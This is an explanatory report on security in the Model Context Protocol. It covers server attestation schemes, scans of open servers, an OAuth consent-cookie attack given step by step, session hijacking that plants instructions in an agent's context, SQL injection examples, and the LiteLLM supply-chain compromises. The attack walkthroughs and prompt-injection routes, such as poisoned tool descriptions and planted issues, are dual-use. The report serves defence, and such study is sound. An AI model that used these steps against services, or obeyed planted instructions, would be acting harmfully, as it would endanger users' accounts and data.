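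Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an MCP extension that combines signatures with other controls. Each server gets a certificate listing the MCP features it may use, and each message carries a code that proves which server sent it. The client labels any prompt that came from a server and asks the user before passing data between servers. The labels are meant to counter attacks through sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server request that the client run a prompt through the model. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, these attacks succeeded 67.2 per cent of the time, and none of the three host applications they examined showed users which prompts came from a server.

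The AttestMCP extension reduced overall attack success from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message. Attacks would probably succeed more often with the default settings, under which AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user about data flow between servers. Asking the user allowed 31.7 per cent of attacks in the isolation test, but the paper reports that only 8.7 per cent of attacks between servers succeeded with AttestMCP, the same figure as for forbidding the flow completely. If the test used that stricter setting, the agent would also have completed far fewer tasks.

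Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP can't stop an authorized server from sending malicious content. They did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

### Attested admission, step by step

Metere's design, attested tool-server admission, requires the host to check a server's signed credentials before using the server, and then limits which of the server's tools the agent can call. It leaves MCP's messages unchanged.

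1. An administrator gives the host a list of trusted public keys. For each key, the list states which levels of sensitive data its owner may approve servers to handle.
2. The server's operator publishes a signed document at a standard web address. It contains the server's identity, publisher, version and approved level, such as "internal" or "confidential". It may also list the web hosts for which it is valid.
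3. The host fetches the document and finds the signing key on its own list. It checks that the key has not expired and may approve that level, and then verifies the signature.
4. The host checks that `rank(server's level) ≥ rank(level the task requires)`. If the document lists web hosts, the server's address must be among them.
5. At each tool call, the host repeats the clearance check and looks for the tool on the company's list for that server. If the tool is missing, the host refuses before sending anything.
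6. The host records the decision in a log that reveals later alterations.

In the strict mode, any failure blocks the server. A permissive mode returns a warning and lets the host continue if it chooses.

Metere works for Enclawed, which built the system to let its agent use Google's Gmail server. Google publishes no signed document of this kind, so Enclawed doesn't check for one and relies on its own signed file instead. The useful protection in that case is the list of tools, which lets the agent search email and create drafts. An attacker can't make the agent call a deletion tool even if Google's server offers one.

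In one test, a language model wrote 27,025 different tool names intended to get past the host's list of allowed names, and 14,378 forged documents. The host refused all of them. The number of attempts adds little evidence, because the host accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. A smaller set of hostile tests was more informative because it exposed a fault in an earlier version, which Enclawed then fixed by tying documents to particular web hosts.

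Metere states that the design does not protect against an admitted server that misbehaves within its permitted tools. The signed document contains no hash of the server's code or tool descriptions, so an operator can change both without invalidating the signature. Metere leaves this to a separate monitor that records each tool's schema after admission and watches for changes. The design also cannot yet withdraw a single document early, which Metere lists as future work.

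### SMCP, step by step

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger extension, the Secure Model Context Protocol. It gives identities to users and agents as well as servers, and attaches information about them to every call.

1. Users, agents, servers and data sources register with a central registry. It checks their evidence and issues each an identity code and a digital credential.
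2. The agent and the server prove their identities to each other by signing fresh challenges. The verifier also checks that neither credential has been revoked.
3. The two sides open a session with a security context, a record of who is acting, on whose behalf, how risky the task is and how sensitive the data is. The agent includes this record in each call.
4. The tool service, which runs the server's tools, passes the record to a policy engine. The engine permits the call, refuses it or permits it with conditions.
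5. The tool service applies the conditions, runs the tool and signs the response.
6. The system logs the call, the decision and the result under a shared identifier, so an investigator can trace them back to the user.

In one of the paper's examples, a data analyst's agent asks for quarterly sales figures. The policy engine permits the query on condition that the service returns only totals, removes personal data and handles at most 5,000 rows.

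SMCP would help a company trace who requested what and limit what an honest server returns. It is weaker against a hostile server, because the tool service both requests the decision and carries it out. A hostile operator could ignore the conditions, copy the data and sign a false response. Hou and colleagues also expect the registry's version history to prevent undetected malicious updates. The history would show that a developer had released version 1.0.16, but someone would still have to read the code to find the added line. They present SMCP as a design and report no tests of how well it stops attacks.

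### Separate contexts

None of these checks can guarantee that a server is safe, so a company can limit what a hostile server can influence. The host could run the translation server in its own session, with no other tools and no access to local files. The host would send that session the text of a public issue and take back only the translation. A poisoned description would then affect an agent that has no private data to steal, and it could not change how the issue-sorter uses GitHub or Slack.

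The translation still enters the issue-sorter's context and may contain planted instructions. That adds little risk here, because the original issue came from a stranger and the company already has to treat it as hostile. A server is more dangerous when it returns something the agent would otherwise trust, such as security scan results. The host can require such results to fit a fixed format, such as a number or one of a few permitted words, but a hostile server can still return a wrong value in that format.

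Separation also can't protect private data that the server needs to do its job. If the company wants `known-bugs.md` translated, the translation server has to receive the file. The company has to either trust the server's operator or run its own copy of the server. If it runs a reviewed, pinned version with a translation model on the same machine, it can block all outgoing connections, so even malicious code would have no direct way to send the file out.

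## Faults that let strangers use a server's access

When a server has its own credential, every caller it accepts can use the access that credential gives. The issue server holds a GitHub token, so anyone whose calls it accepts can open issues under the company's name without seeing the token. Even a developer who is honest, unlike the stranger behind the translation server, can expose this access by mistake. The developer may forget to check callers, or may write code that confuses one caller with another or passes on input that makes a tool do more than it should.

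### Servers that accept anyone

An engineer might move the issue server to a cloud hosting platform so that colleagues can reach it. As Padilla points out, platforms such as Vercel and Railway give each program a public web address and don't require a login. Unless the engineer adds one, a stranger who finds the address can list the server's tools and call any of them. The stranger doesn't need an agent or a planted issue, so a model that resists prompt injection offers no protection.

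For his July 2026 scans, Padilla collected possible addresses from eleven sources, including public logs of web certificates, software registries, MCP directories and search engines for internet-connected machines. His software sent each address an `initialize` message, which opened a connection in earlier revisions of MCP, and counted the address as a server if the reply had the right form. He confirmed 640 servers in four rounds of scanning, then tested 414 of them with mostly harmless versions of known attacks.

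Of those 414 servers, 380 (91.8 per cent) had no OAuth login, but some of these asked for an API key or a fixed token instead, so fewer were open to everyone. The round of 21 July gives a better measure of open access. In that round, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23 per cent) let callers use tools without any credential. That share is probably too high for public servers as a whole, because servers that refused the opening message for lack of a login were not counted as confirmed.

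*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger scan of 28,715 addresses from two of the same search engines, which confirmed 7,973 live servers.

| Login required | Servers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55 |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45 |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00 |

The two studies drew on different sources, which may explain part of the gap between 23 and 41 per cent. Padilla also notes that the larger scan did not call any tools, so some of the servers it counted as open may answer the opening message from anyone but check each tool call. Neither scan covered servers inside private networks. An earlier count of 1,862 open servers is now only of historical interest.

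Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with little to steal. One, however, let anyone who connected look up more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out the login by mistake.

Padilla found 687 tools on the confirmed servers that appeared to let anyone run system commands without logging in, with names such as `bash_execute`. He identified them from their names, descriptions and inputs, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands, so some may be less powerful than they sound. If such a tool works as described, a stranger can use it to print the server's environment variables, and so can read the server's key as well as use it through the server.

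Three days after the round of 21 July, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared, which Padilla attributes mainly to short-lived experiments and automated test runs. But only 9 of the 41 he rated most dangerous were gone. A server that disappears may return at another address with the same fault.

Padilla worked alone and hasn't measured how often his automated tests are wrong. He checked his 68 reported vulnerabilities by hand, so they are stronger evidence than his larger totals for each type of fault. When he wrote, he had published 19 of the 68 and was withholding the other 49 to give developers time to respond.

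He blames the missing logins on MCP's history. The protocol was designed mainly for local servers, which the operating system already separates from the outside world, and the developer kits did not start requiring a login when servers moved onto the web. He recommends that the kits turn on OAuth by default for every web server. This would prevent the customer-database mistake, and someone building a quick demonstration would only have to change one setting to turn it off.

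Requiring a login by default would not fix faults in the login itself. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. On 114 of them, an anonymous caller could register a client with any return address. The sample included only servers with open registration and left out those behind strict company controls, so it doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed.

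A server on a laptop can also accept requests from strangers if it listens on a local network port and requires no credential. Model Context Protocol guidance warns of DNS rebinding, in which the user opens an attacker's web page and the attacker makes the page's domain name point to the user's computer. The browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site, so code on the page can call the server and read its replies. The server can prevent this by requiring a token or by communicating over stdio instead of a network port.

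### One account for many callers

A server can require a login and still give callers access they shouldn't have. Suppose the issue server uses one GitHub account, called a service account, for all callers. Bob, a contractor, can sign in to the server to report bugs, but he has no access to the private repository on GitHub. He uses the server's `get_file` tool to request `known-bugs.md` from that repository. The server checks that Bob's login is valid, and GitHub checks that the service account is allowed to read the file. Neither checks whether Bob is allowed to read it, so he receives it.

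The server could check Bob's permissions itself before making the request. It would then need an up-to-date copy of GitHub's access rules, and Bob might keep his access for a while after an administrator removes it on GitHub. Using Bob's own GitHub token avoids both problems.

A server that keeps a separate token for each user can still use the wrong one. If it stores Alice's token under the name `github`, it may use that token when Bob makes a call. It should store each token under both the user and the service, and take the user's name from the verified login rather than from a tool argument, where Bob could enter Alice's name.

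In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this fault caller identity confusion. They analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers to see whether each sensitive operation depended on who requested it, and ran some of the servers to confirm the results. In 2,846 of the 6,137 servers (46.4 per cent), authorization was missing, or the server saved it and reused it for later calls.

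That figure overstates the immediate danger. A local server with one user can safely reuse an approval, because nobody else can call it. The fault matters when a second person or program can reach the server, for example when a developer puts a tool written for one user on a shared network. A smaller check by Huang and colleagues better indicates the practical risk. It found that 8 of 87 popular MCP-related projects had login faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

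Caching can mix up users' data as well as their tokens. Under the July 2026 revision, a server specifies how long a client may keep its tool lists and the documents it returns, and whether different users may share them. If a server wrongly marks Alice's private document as shareable, a gateway that caches it could give it to Bob.

In a June 2025 notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana, which makes project-management software, warned customers that a bug in its MCP server might have exposed their information to other users of the server. Asana found the bug on 4 June, and no outside attack was involved. Its status updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), confirm that it found a bug and kept the server offline until 17 June, but don't mention exposed data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the exposure lasted about a month.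 These sources show that data may have been exposed, but not how many customers had data that someone else saw.

### The consent-cookie attack

A server can also treat an attacker's program as one the user has approved. This can happen when an MCP server runs a login service for its own clients and signs in upstream as a single client. Developers often build servers this way because most upstream login services don't let new clients register automatically. Obsidian Security tested 660 of these upstream services, and only 27 allowed automatic registration.

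Suppose the server's fixed client ID upstream is `mcp-server`. According to Model Context Protocol guidance, the attack requires four conditions.

- The server uses the same client ID upstream for every MCP client.
- Any client can register with the server and choose its own return address.
- After a user approves `mcp-server`, the upstream login service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
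- The server doesn't ask the user to approve each new client before sending the browser upstream.

The attack then takes these steps.

1. Alice connects her usual client. She approves `mcp-server` on the upstream consent page, and her browser stores the cookie.
2. The attacker registers a client with the MCP server and gives `attacker.example` as its return address.
3. The attacker sends Alice a link that starts a login for the new client.
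4. Alice clicks the link. The upstream login service recognizes `mcp-server` and the cookie, so it doesn't show a consent page.
5. The upstream service returns an authorization code, and the MCP server exchanges it for a token with Alice's access.
6. The MCP server creates a code of its own and sends it, through Alice's browser, to `attacker.example`.
7. The attacker exchanges this code for a token that works at the MCP server, and can now call its tools as Alice.

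The attacker can use Alice's access through the server without ever receiving the upstream token. PKCE, which makes an intercepted code useless to a thief, doesn't prevent this because the attacker's client started the login and already has the verifier that goes with the code.

Per-client consent blocks the attack before step 4. The MCP server keeps a list of the clients each user has approved and checks it before contacting the upstream service. The attacker's client isn't on Alice's list, so the server shows its own consent page.

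The attacker can give the client a familiar name, so the return address may be the only sign on the consent page that something is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that 72 of the 119 servers they studied didn't show this address. A safer server also restricts which return addresses a client may register, so it rejects `attacker.example` before the consent page appears.

### Approving the attacker's client from another browser

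Obsidian Security found a way around the extra consent page. The attacker starts the login in their own browser and approves their own client on that page. When the MCP server redirects the browser to the upstream service, the attacker copies the address and sends it to Alice instead. Opening it takes her directly to the upstream service, so she never sees the MCP server's consent page. Her old cookie gets her past the upstream page, and the attacker receives the code.

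The server has to check that the browser returning from the upstream service is the one in which somebody approved the client. After the approval, it creates a random `state` value and links it to a cookie in that browser. When a browser returns, the server compares the `state` value with the browser's cookie. Alice's browser doesn't have the attacker's cookie, so the server refuses to issue a code.

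The server must not set the cookie until the user has approved the request, because otherwise an attacker could skip the consent page and still pass the check. Model Context Protocol guidance also requires each `state` value to work only once and to expire soon, for instance after ten minutes.

Even this check can fail if the attacker can put their own cookie into Alice's browser, which someone who controls another subdomain of the server's site may be able to do. Obsidian Security tested this attack against the website builder Wix by simulating a compromised subdomain on its own computer. Cookies whose names begin with `__Host-` prevent the attack, because a browser accepts them only from the exact host that will receive them.

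Obsidian Security found faults of this kind in working services and reported them in July and August 2025. The payment company Square had a consent page on its MCP server, but an attacker could approve their own client and pass the rest of the login to a victim. If the victim had used the server before, one click gave the attacker access to the victim's transactions and bank account details. Square's first fix restricted the return addresses of new clients, but the attack still worked with clients registered earlier.

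The affected companies had fixed the faults by late September, and the protocol's guidance covered them from November. Zhou and colleagues later found a related fault on 7 of the 119 servers they tested. These servers put the client's return address inside the `state` value and accepted it without checking when it came back, so an attacker could change the address in a login link and receive the victim's code.

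### Session hijacking

Until July 2026, a remote MCP server could give each connecting client a session ID, which the client sent with every later message. Some servers treated the ID as proof that the user had logged in, so anyone who obtained or guessed it could make calls as that user.

An attacker could also use a stolen session ID to plant instructions. Suppose a company runs two copies of a server that share one queue of messages for clients. An attacker sends a message to the second copy with Alice's session ID. The first copy finds it in the queue under her ID and delivers it to her client as if it were a normal reply. The attacker's text is then in her agent's context, even if the attacker never gained access to her data.

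The Model Context Protocol guidance for these servers requires them to check authorization on every request and forbids them to use sessions as a login. It also recommends storing messages under a combined name:

`<user ID>:<session ID>`

The server must take the user ID from the verified token. That way, if Mallory sends a message with Alice's session ID, the server stores the message under Mallory's user ID, and Alice's client never receives it.

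The revision of 28 July 2026 removes protocol sessions. Each request now carries the information that client and server used to exchange once, at the start of a session. In its announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this mainly as a way to run servers on ordinary web infrastructure, because any copy of a server can now handle any request. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* describes problems that sessions caused, such as clients having to reconnect when a machine failed.

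The change also helps security because the protocol no longer has a session ID to steal. A server may now question the user only while handling a request from that user's client. Servers that follow older revisions still use sessions and need the earlier protections.

Developers still have to check that stored data, such as a shopping basket, belongs to the caller. The revision also removed a request that listed a client's long-running tasks, because without sessions a server could not safely limit the list to one client.

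The new `requestState` mechanism needs similar care. When a server needs input from the user during a call, it returns a question with a record of its progress, and the client sends the record back with the answer. In the announcement's example, the question is whether to delete three files, and the record holds their names in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. If the server accepted the returned record without checking it, a hostile client could replace the names and delete other files. The server can prevent this by signing the record and checking the caller's permissions again before it deletes anything.

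### How an injection flaw widens a tool

Even a server that identifies every caller correctly can give away too much access if it doesn't handle their input safely. Suppose the company's database holds both public and private issues, and the `find_issues` tool should return only public ones with a given label. The server inserts the label into this query:

```
SELECT title FROM issues
WHERE public = 1 AND label = '<label>'
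```

With the label `bug`, the tool works as intended. But a caller can also enter `bug' OR 'a' = 'a`, and the database then receives:

```
SELECT title FROM issues
WHERE public = 1 AND label = 'bug' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The quotation mark in the caller's text ends the label early, and the database treats the rest as part of the query. Since `'a' = 'a'` is always true, the query returns every title, including the private ones. With other inputs, a caller might read the customer table, and some databases would also accept a second command that deletes it.

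The flaw removes the tool's limit on access and leaves only the credential's, so the caller may be able to do nearly everything the server's database account permits. The tool still has one harmless-looking argument, so someone who reviews only its name, description and schema won't see the added access.

As with `create_issue`, the server should send the caller's text separately from the query. If the developer forgets to do this, a database account with few permissions limits the damage. Requiring a login is not enough, because an attacker can plant an issue that leads a logged-in agent to send the harmful label.

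Padilla confirmed a flaw of this kind in a server for searching document collections. When he entered an always-true condition in the search box, the reply became much larger, which showed that the database had run the condition. He did not read or keep the documents, and the developer has released a fix.

Tools that fetch web pages have a similar weakness, because a server's position inside a network also gives it access. One server that Padilla tested would fetch any address a caller supplied, including the internal address where cloud machines obtain temporary credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, versus 0.3 seconds in his baseline test. Padilla infers that the caller could have obtained those credentials, but the delay might also mean the server tried to connect and got no answer. The developer has since limited the tool to approved sites.

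### Akamai's review of official servers

Akamai, a web delivery and security company, looked for such faults in about 300 official MCP servers in research it presented in 2026. It used an automated, AI-assisted tool to examine how the servers checked callers and passed commands to the systems behind them. It describes vulnerabilities in three servers, for the database products Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. It doesn't report how many of the 300 had faults, so the results don't give a failure rate.

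The Doris server checked each user's login and inspected queries before running them. But it did not inspect the database name, an argument it placed in front of the query, so an attacker could put complete SQL commands in that argument. The query checker made this worse by examining only the first part of the text it received. The fault affects versions 0.6 and earlier. Apache released a fix in December 2025, a little over a month after Akamai reported the fault.

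The Pinot server, made by StarTree, accepted web connections on every network interface of its machine and did not require a login. Its tool ran any SQL query that began with `SELECT`, the command for reading data, so anyone who could reach the server could read any table its account could access. The vulnerability has a severity score of 10 out of 10. Akamai warns that attackers could take over the database completely, but it doesn't explain how queries that begin with `SELECT` would allow this.

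StarTree added an OAuth option in October 2025, which keeps strangers out if the operator turns it on. Akamai reports that the weak query check is still in the code. An agent with a valid login could therefore read tables its user had no reason to open.

Alibaba's server had one tool, which searched for descriptions of database tables and required no login. A stranger could use it to learn the tables' names and structure, which would help in planning an attack but wouldn't by itself expose the tables' records. Akamai reported the fault in November 2025. Alibaba decided not to fix it, and Akamai lists every version as affected.

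Akamai sells security products and chose these three cases to illustrate a wider problem. Its technical conclusion is still sound, because the three servers failed in ways web developers have known about for decades. The Doris server already had a login, user clearance levels and a query checker, but one unchecked argument was enough to bypass the checker.

### The dispute over start-up commands

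A client starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration. An attacker who can choose that command can run any program with the client's privileges, even if the server has no flaws. Model Context Protocol guidance gives the example of a command that installs a package and then sends the user's SSH key to an outside address.

OX Security, a security company, calls this design a systemic flaw. Anthropic calls it expected behaviour that needs the user's permission.

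The case for calling it a flaw is that the same weakness can appear in every application that lets someone configure a local server. Each developer has to add a check, and some won't realize they need one. A safer design in the shared protocol or its developer kits would protect all these applications.

The counterargument is that this function is meant to start programs. Someone who installs a local server has decided to run its code, and nothing in the protocol distinguishes useful programs from harmful ones. A list of permitted commands would not help much, since common commands such as `npx` and `python` can run almost any code.

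Anthropic's argument works best when the person who chooses the command understands what it will do and owns the computer it runs on. It is much weaker for a hosted service that lets customers enter a start-up command in a web form. The customer's permission doesn't cover the service's machine or the other customers whose keys may be stored there. Such a service should offer a fixed list of servers or run each customer's server in a separate sandbox.

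The guidance also describes an attack in which the user never chooses a command. Some clients use a local proxy that starts servers on request from a web page. An attacker who can run code in that page may steal its token for the proxy and use the token to start any program. The guidance recommends sandboxing the programs the proxy starts and requiring extra authorization for dangerous commands.

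The protocol's rules keep the start-up mechanism and make clients responsible for asking permission. A client that offers one-click installation must show the full command, warn that it will run code on the user's computer, and wait for approval. It should also highlight risky commands.

Even when users see the full command, they may not be able to judge whether it is safe. `npx issue-helper` looks harmless whether the package labels issues or steals keys, so an attentive user could approve either one. A sandbox protects users better because it limits what the program can reach even after they approve a malicious package.

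## When the component holding all the keys is broken into

An attacker who exploits a flaw in an MCP server can usually act only through the server's tools, but one who takes over the server, proxy or broker itself can read the keys it holds and use them from another computer. A break-in at a credential broker can do more damage, because the broker protects many agents by keeping all their keys in one place.

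### A hundred agents and five hundred keys

Suppose a company has 100 agents, each with five keys of its own. It can leave the keys with the agents or put all 500 in one broker that makes the calls itself.

| What the attacker compromises | Keys left with the agents | Keys in one broker |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 5 keys copied | None copied, but 5 usable through the broker |
| All 100 agents | 500 keys copied | None copied, but 500 usable through the broker |
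| The broker | Does not apply | 500 keys copied |

Let `p` be the chance that an attacker compromises a given agent in a year, and `q` the chance for the broker. The average number of keys copied in a year is then

`keys left with the agents: 100 × 5 × p = 500p`

`keys in one broker: 500 × q = 500q`

By this measure, the broker is better whenever `q` is smaller than `p`, which means it only has to be harder to break into than one typical agent. That is not a demanding standard, since agents read strangers' text and run code they have just written. If `p` is 2 per cent and `q` is 0.5 per cent, the company loses an average of ten keys a year without the broker and 2.5 with it.

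With the same figures, and if attacks on different agents are independent, the company without a broker has an 87 per cent chance of losing some keys each year, but will probably lose only a few sets of five. With the broker, it has a one in 200 chance each year of losing all 500 at once. A company that could survive many small thefts but not one large one might reasonably choose to go without the broker, even though it would lose more keys on average.

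To choose between them, the company would need to know `p` and `q` for its own systems, and how often a single cause affects many agents at once. If all 100 agents install the same malicious package, the company can lose all 500 keys even without a broker. It would also need to know how soon it would notice each kind of theft and what the keys can do, since one key to the live customer database may matter more than the other 499. The company can't get `p` or `q` from incident reports, because they leave out the agents and brokers that nobody broke into.

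### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies use to reach many AI model providers through one program, which holds a key for each provider. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated build. The build didn't pin the scanner to a specific version, and attackers had published a malicious one five days earlier. The scanner shared an environment with the steps that published releases, so it could read the long-lived PyPI credentials stored there as environment variables. The attackers then uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source code.

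Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the two versions worked. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server file and ran when a program loaded it. Version 1.82.8 also had a startup file, `litellm_init.pth`, which ran the code whenever Python started. The code collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain that does not belong to LiteLLM. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a program that fetched further instructions.

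Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. According to Willison (2026), FutureSearch, a company among the first to report the attack, used PyPI's public data to count 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. The longer window accounts for most of the gap between the download counts. PyPI's account is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and breaks its figure down into stages. Automated builds download the same package many times, so neither count gives the number of victims.

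The amount stolen is less certain. Hartman's CB4A draft refers to an estimated 300 GB of compressed credentials and about 500,000 "corporate identities". BleepingComputer, in a report reposted by Fixed Intel, gave a similar count from its sources but could not confirm it, and that count was of separate transfers of stolen data, many of them duplicates. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive from the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. This is better evidence of how widely the theft reached, though a company's domain may be in the archive because of one employee's laptop.

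The attack only partly illustrates what happens when one component holds many keys, which is what Hartman uses it to show. The malware searched whole machines, and many of them were not gateways. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the company found the malware after an MCP plugin in the coding application Cursor installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug in the malware crashed the machine by starting too many copies of Python. The secrets at risk on that machine were the developer's own.

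On a machine that did run the gateway, the environment might also contain the model providers' keys and the password to the gateway's database. But LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy of the gateway, used fixed versions of its dependencies and did not include the malicious code, so customers who ran that image did not have their keys stolen.

### Attacks on the gateway's own store

A flaw made public the next month gave attackers direct access to the keys LiteLLM stored. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) reports that the gateway checked each API key by putting the caller's text straight into a database query. An attacker without a valid key could send database commands in place of one and get into the database.

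The security company Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after it appeared in a public database, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026). The attackers targeted three tables, which can hold the gateway's own access keys, the providers' credentials and configuration values, according to VPN Central's *Critical LiteLLM SQL injection flaw is already being exploited in the wild*. At that stage, nobody had confirmed that the attackers had used any stolen credentials.

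In October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, and this time it reached the official Docker images as well as PyPI. Besides searching the machine, the malware queried the gateway's table of stored provider credentials. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that within about four and a half hours, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use.

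The attack began with an experimental agent platform that held credentials for agents. In May, someone at LiteLLM had committed its master key to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, attackers used it to enter the platform and take a GitHub token. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave access to every repository. The attackers used it to steal two engineers' tokens, then started the malicious release with one and approved it with the other. Early reports blamed tokens in log files, but LiteLLM corrected that account on 23 October.

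A token that could only propose changes in one repository would have been much less useful to the intruders. The company's limits on what a key can do matter most once an intruder has copied the key out of the broker, because the broker's own rules no longer apply.

### What each defence leaves to an intruder

The broker must be able to use its keys, so an attacker who controls the running broker can use at least some of them too. The defences below reduce how many keys the attacker gets or how long the theft goes unnoticed.

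The first is envelope encryption, which encrypts the stored keys in two layers. The broker encrypts each API key with a separate data key. A key management service (KMS), which runs outside the broker, then encrypts that data key with a master key that never leaves the service. The broker stores only the two results:

`stored key = Encrypt(data key, API key)`

`wrapped data key = Encrypt(master key, data key)`

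To use the API key, the broker calls the KMS to unwrap the data key. A thief who copies a backup, or reads the tables through a flaw like LiteLLM's, gets only encrypted text. But an attacker who controls the broker can make the same KMS calls and decrypt all 500 keys in a few minutes.

The company can make that harder by having a separate component authorize each decryption. Posta announces such a design for the commercial version of agentgateway, where the component that stores the encrypted tokens can't decrypt them with its own credentials. He acknowledges that the design still has some leaks. If the authorizing component requires Alice's current login before it releases her GitHub token, the intruder can't copy every token at once, but can copy Alice's the next time her agent makes a call. Unused tokens stay safe, but if most agents work every day, an intruder who stays for a week may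 collect most of the tokens.

Clearing keys from memory after use limits what an attacker can steal by briefly reading the broker's memory. Theft from memory is a real risk, since the malicious Trivy code copied secrets from the memory of the program running the build. Even in Hartman's design, the key has to be in memory while the broker uses it to obtain a temporary token, and a proxy that adds the real key to every request needs it in memory each time. An attacker who controls the broker can wait until the key is in memory, or change the program to keep a copy.

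Keeping keys in separate stores limits how many an intruder gets from one break-in. If the company splits its 500 keys evenly among ten brokers, each with its own database and master key, an intruder who breaks into one gets 50. A provider that serves many customers can separate their keys in the same way. The running programs must be separate too, because an intruder who takes over a process that can open every customer's store can get all the keys. Ten brokers running the same software also share its flaws, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into the rest.

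A company can restrict the broker's network connections in both directions. If only the company's agents can connect to the broker, strangers can't send it a malicious login request. If the broker can connect only to the KMS, the log and the services its agents use, malware can't send keys to a domain like `models.litellm.cloud`. The intruder can still send them to a permitted service. The Trivy malware was written to do this if it couldn't reach the attackers' server, using the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository and upload the stolen data there. A company whose coding agents use the broker can't block GitHub, but it can block requests that create repositories, provided it enforces the rule in a proxy separate from the broker.

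A decoy credential is a key that no agent has any reason to use. The company puts a few among the real ones, and any attempt to read or use one raises an alarm. Hartman includes decoys even in the smallest version of his design. They catch a thief who copies the whole store and tries every key, but they can miss an intruder who first watches the broker to see which keys the agents use and then takes only those. The alarm should come from the KMS or the service that receives the decoy, because the intruder can switch off any alarm in the broker. When the alarm goes off, the intruder may already have copied the real keys, but the company can start replacing them.

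Logs outside the broker's control show what the intruder did. In the October attack, the intruders used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release process, which left investigators with less evidence. The broker can't edit Hartman's log, and a hash links each entry to the one before it so that alterations show. An attacker who controls the broker can still leave out new entries or write false ones. The KMS separately records decryptions and GitHub records calls, so the company can look for GitHub calls with no matching entry in the broker's log.

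After a break-in, the company has to assume the intruder copied every key the broker could read. Datadog Security Labs advises first replacing the credentials that can publish code, control build systems, read shared secrets or create infrastructure. Replacing keys is much faster if the company already has a list of what each one gives access to and who can replace it. Someone also has to check that each old key no longer works, a step LiteLLM missed in May.

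### When the broker fails

Hartman's broker fails closed, meaning it refuses requests it can't check or record. If it failed open, an attacker would have a reason to crash the policy component or fill the log's storage, because the broker would then grant requests without checking or recording them.

Failing closed turns small faults into outages. If the broker depends on four parts, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time and fails independently, all four work together

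`0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6 per cent`

of the time. That is about 35 hours of lost service a year, compared with nine for a single part. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can stop every agent in the company by disabling any one of them.

Hartman allows some work to continue during lesser faults. If the system that asks people for approval is down, the broker still approves low-risk requests automatically and refuses the others. If the identity system is down, agents keep working until their certificates expire, but no new agent can start. A company could make similar distinctions among its own tasks. The issue-sorter can wait until morning, but an agent that restarts failed servers may need its key most during the fault that took down the broker.

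The two-person emergency override in Hartman's design bypasses only the policy component, so it doesn't help when the vault or the log is down. For those outages, the company could keep a few essential keys offline in a sealed store that takes two people to open. Because those keys bypass the broker, the company should replace them after each use. Hartman requires a review after every use of the override. An attacker who has stolen one approver's credentials might cause an outage in the hope that tired staff will approve an emergency request.

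Safeguards can also weaken gradually, without any emergency. After the March attack, LiteLLM restricted releases to one account tied to a particular laptop in its office. Early in the week of the October attack, it temporarily widened that permission so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The attackers held tokens that met the relaxed rule. Hartman rates pressure to relax safeguards as a high-severity threat and treats the remaining risk as a management problem. That seems right, because no broker can stop its own administrators from changing its rules.

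### What else an intruder can read

An intruder who takes over a proxy can also read the traffic it decrypts. That traffic may include source code or customer records, which the company can't replace the way it replaces a leaked key. If the proxy carries the model's replies, the intruder can alter them to make an agent call any of its tools, without having to plant text for the model to read.

Keys can also be exposed to staff without a break-in. LiteLLM lets customers add their own checks on requests. LiteLLM says it found in March that if such a check returned the whole request, the gateway could copy the request's headers, including plaintext API keys, into its spending logs and monitoring data. Administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could then read the keys. LiteLLM could not determine how long this had gone on.

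Hartman's log leaves out the contents of requests. A company that keeps the contents for investigations could store them separately, delete them after a short time and let fewer people read them. The company would then have less for an attacker to copy, but it would also be less able to find out what a previous attacker took.

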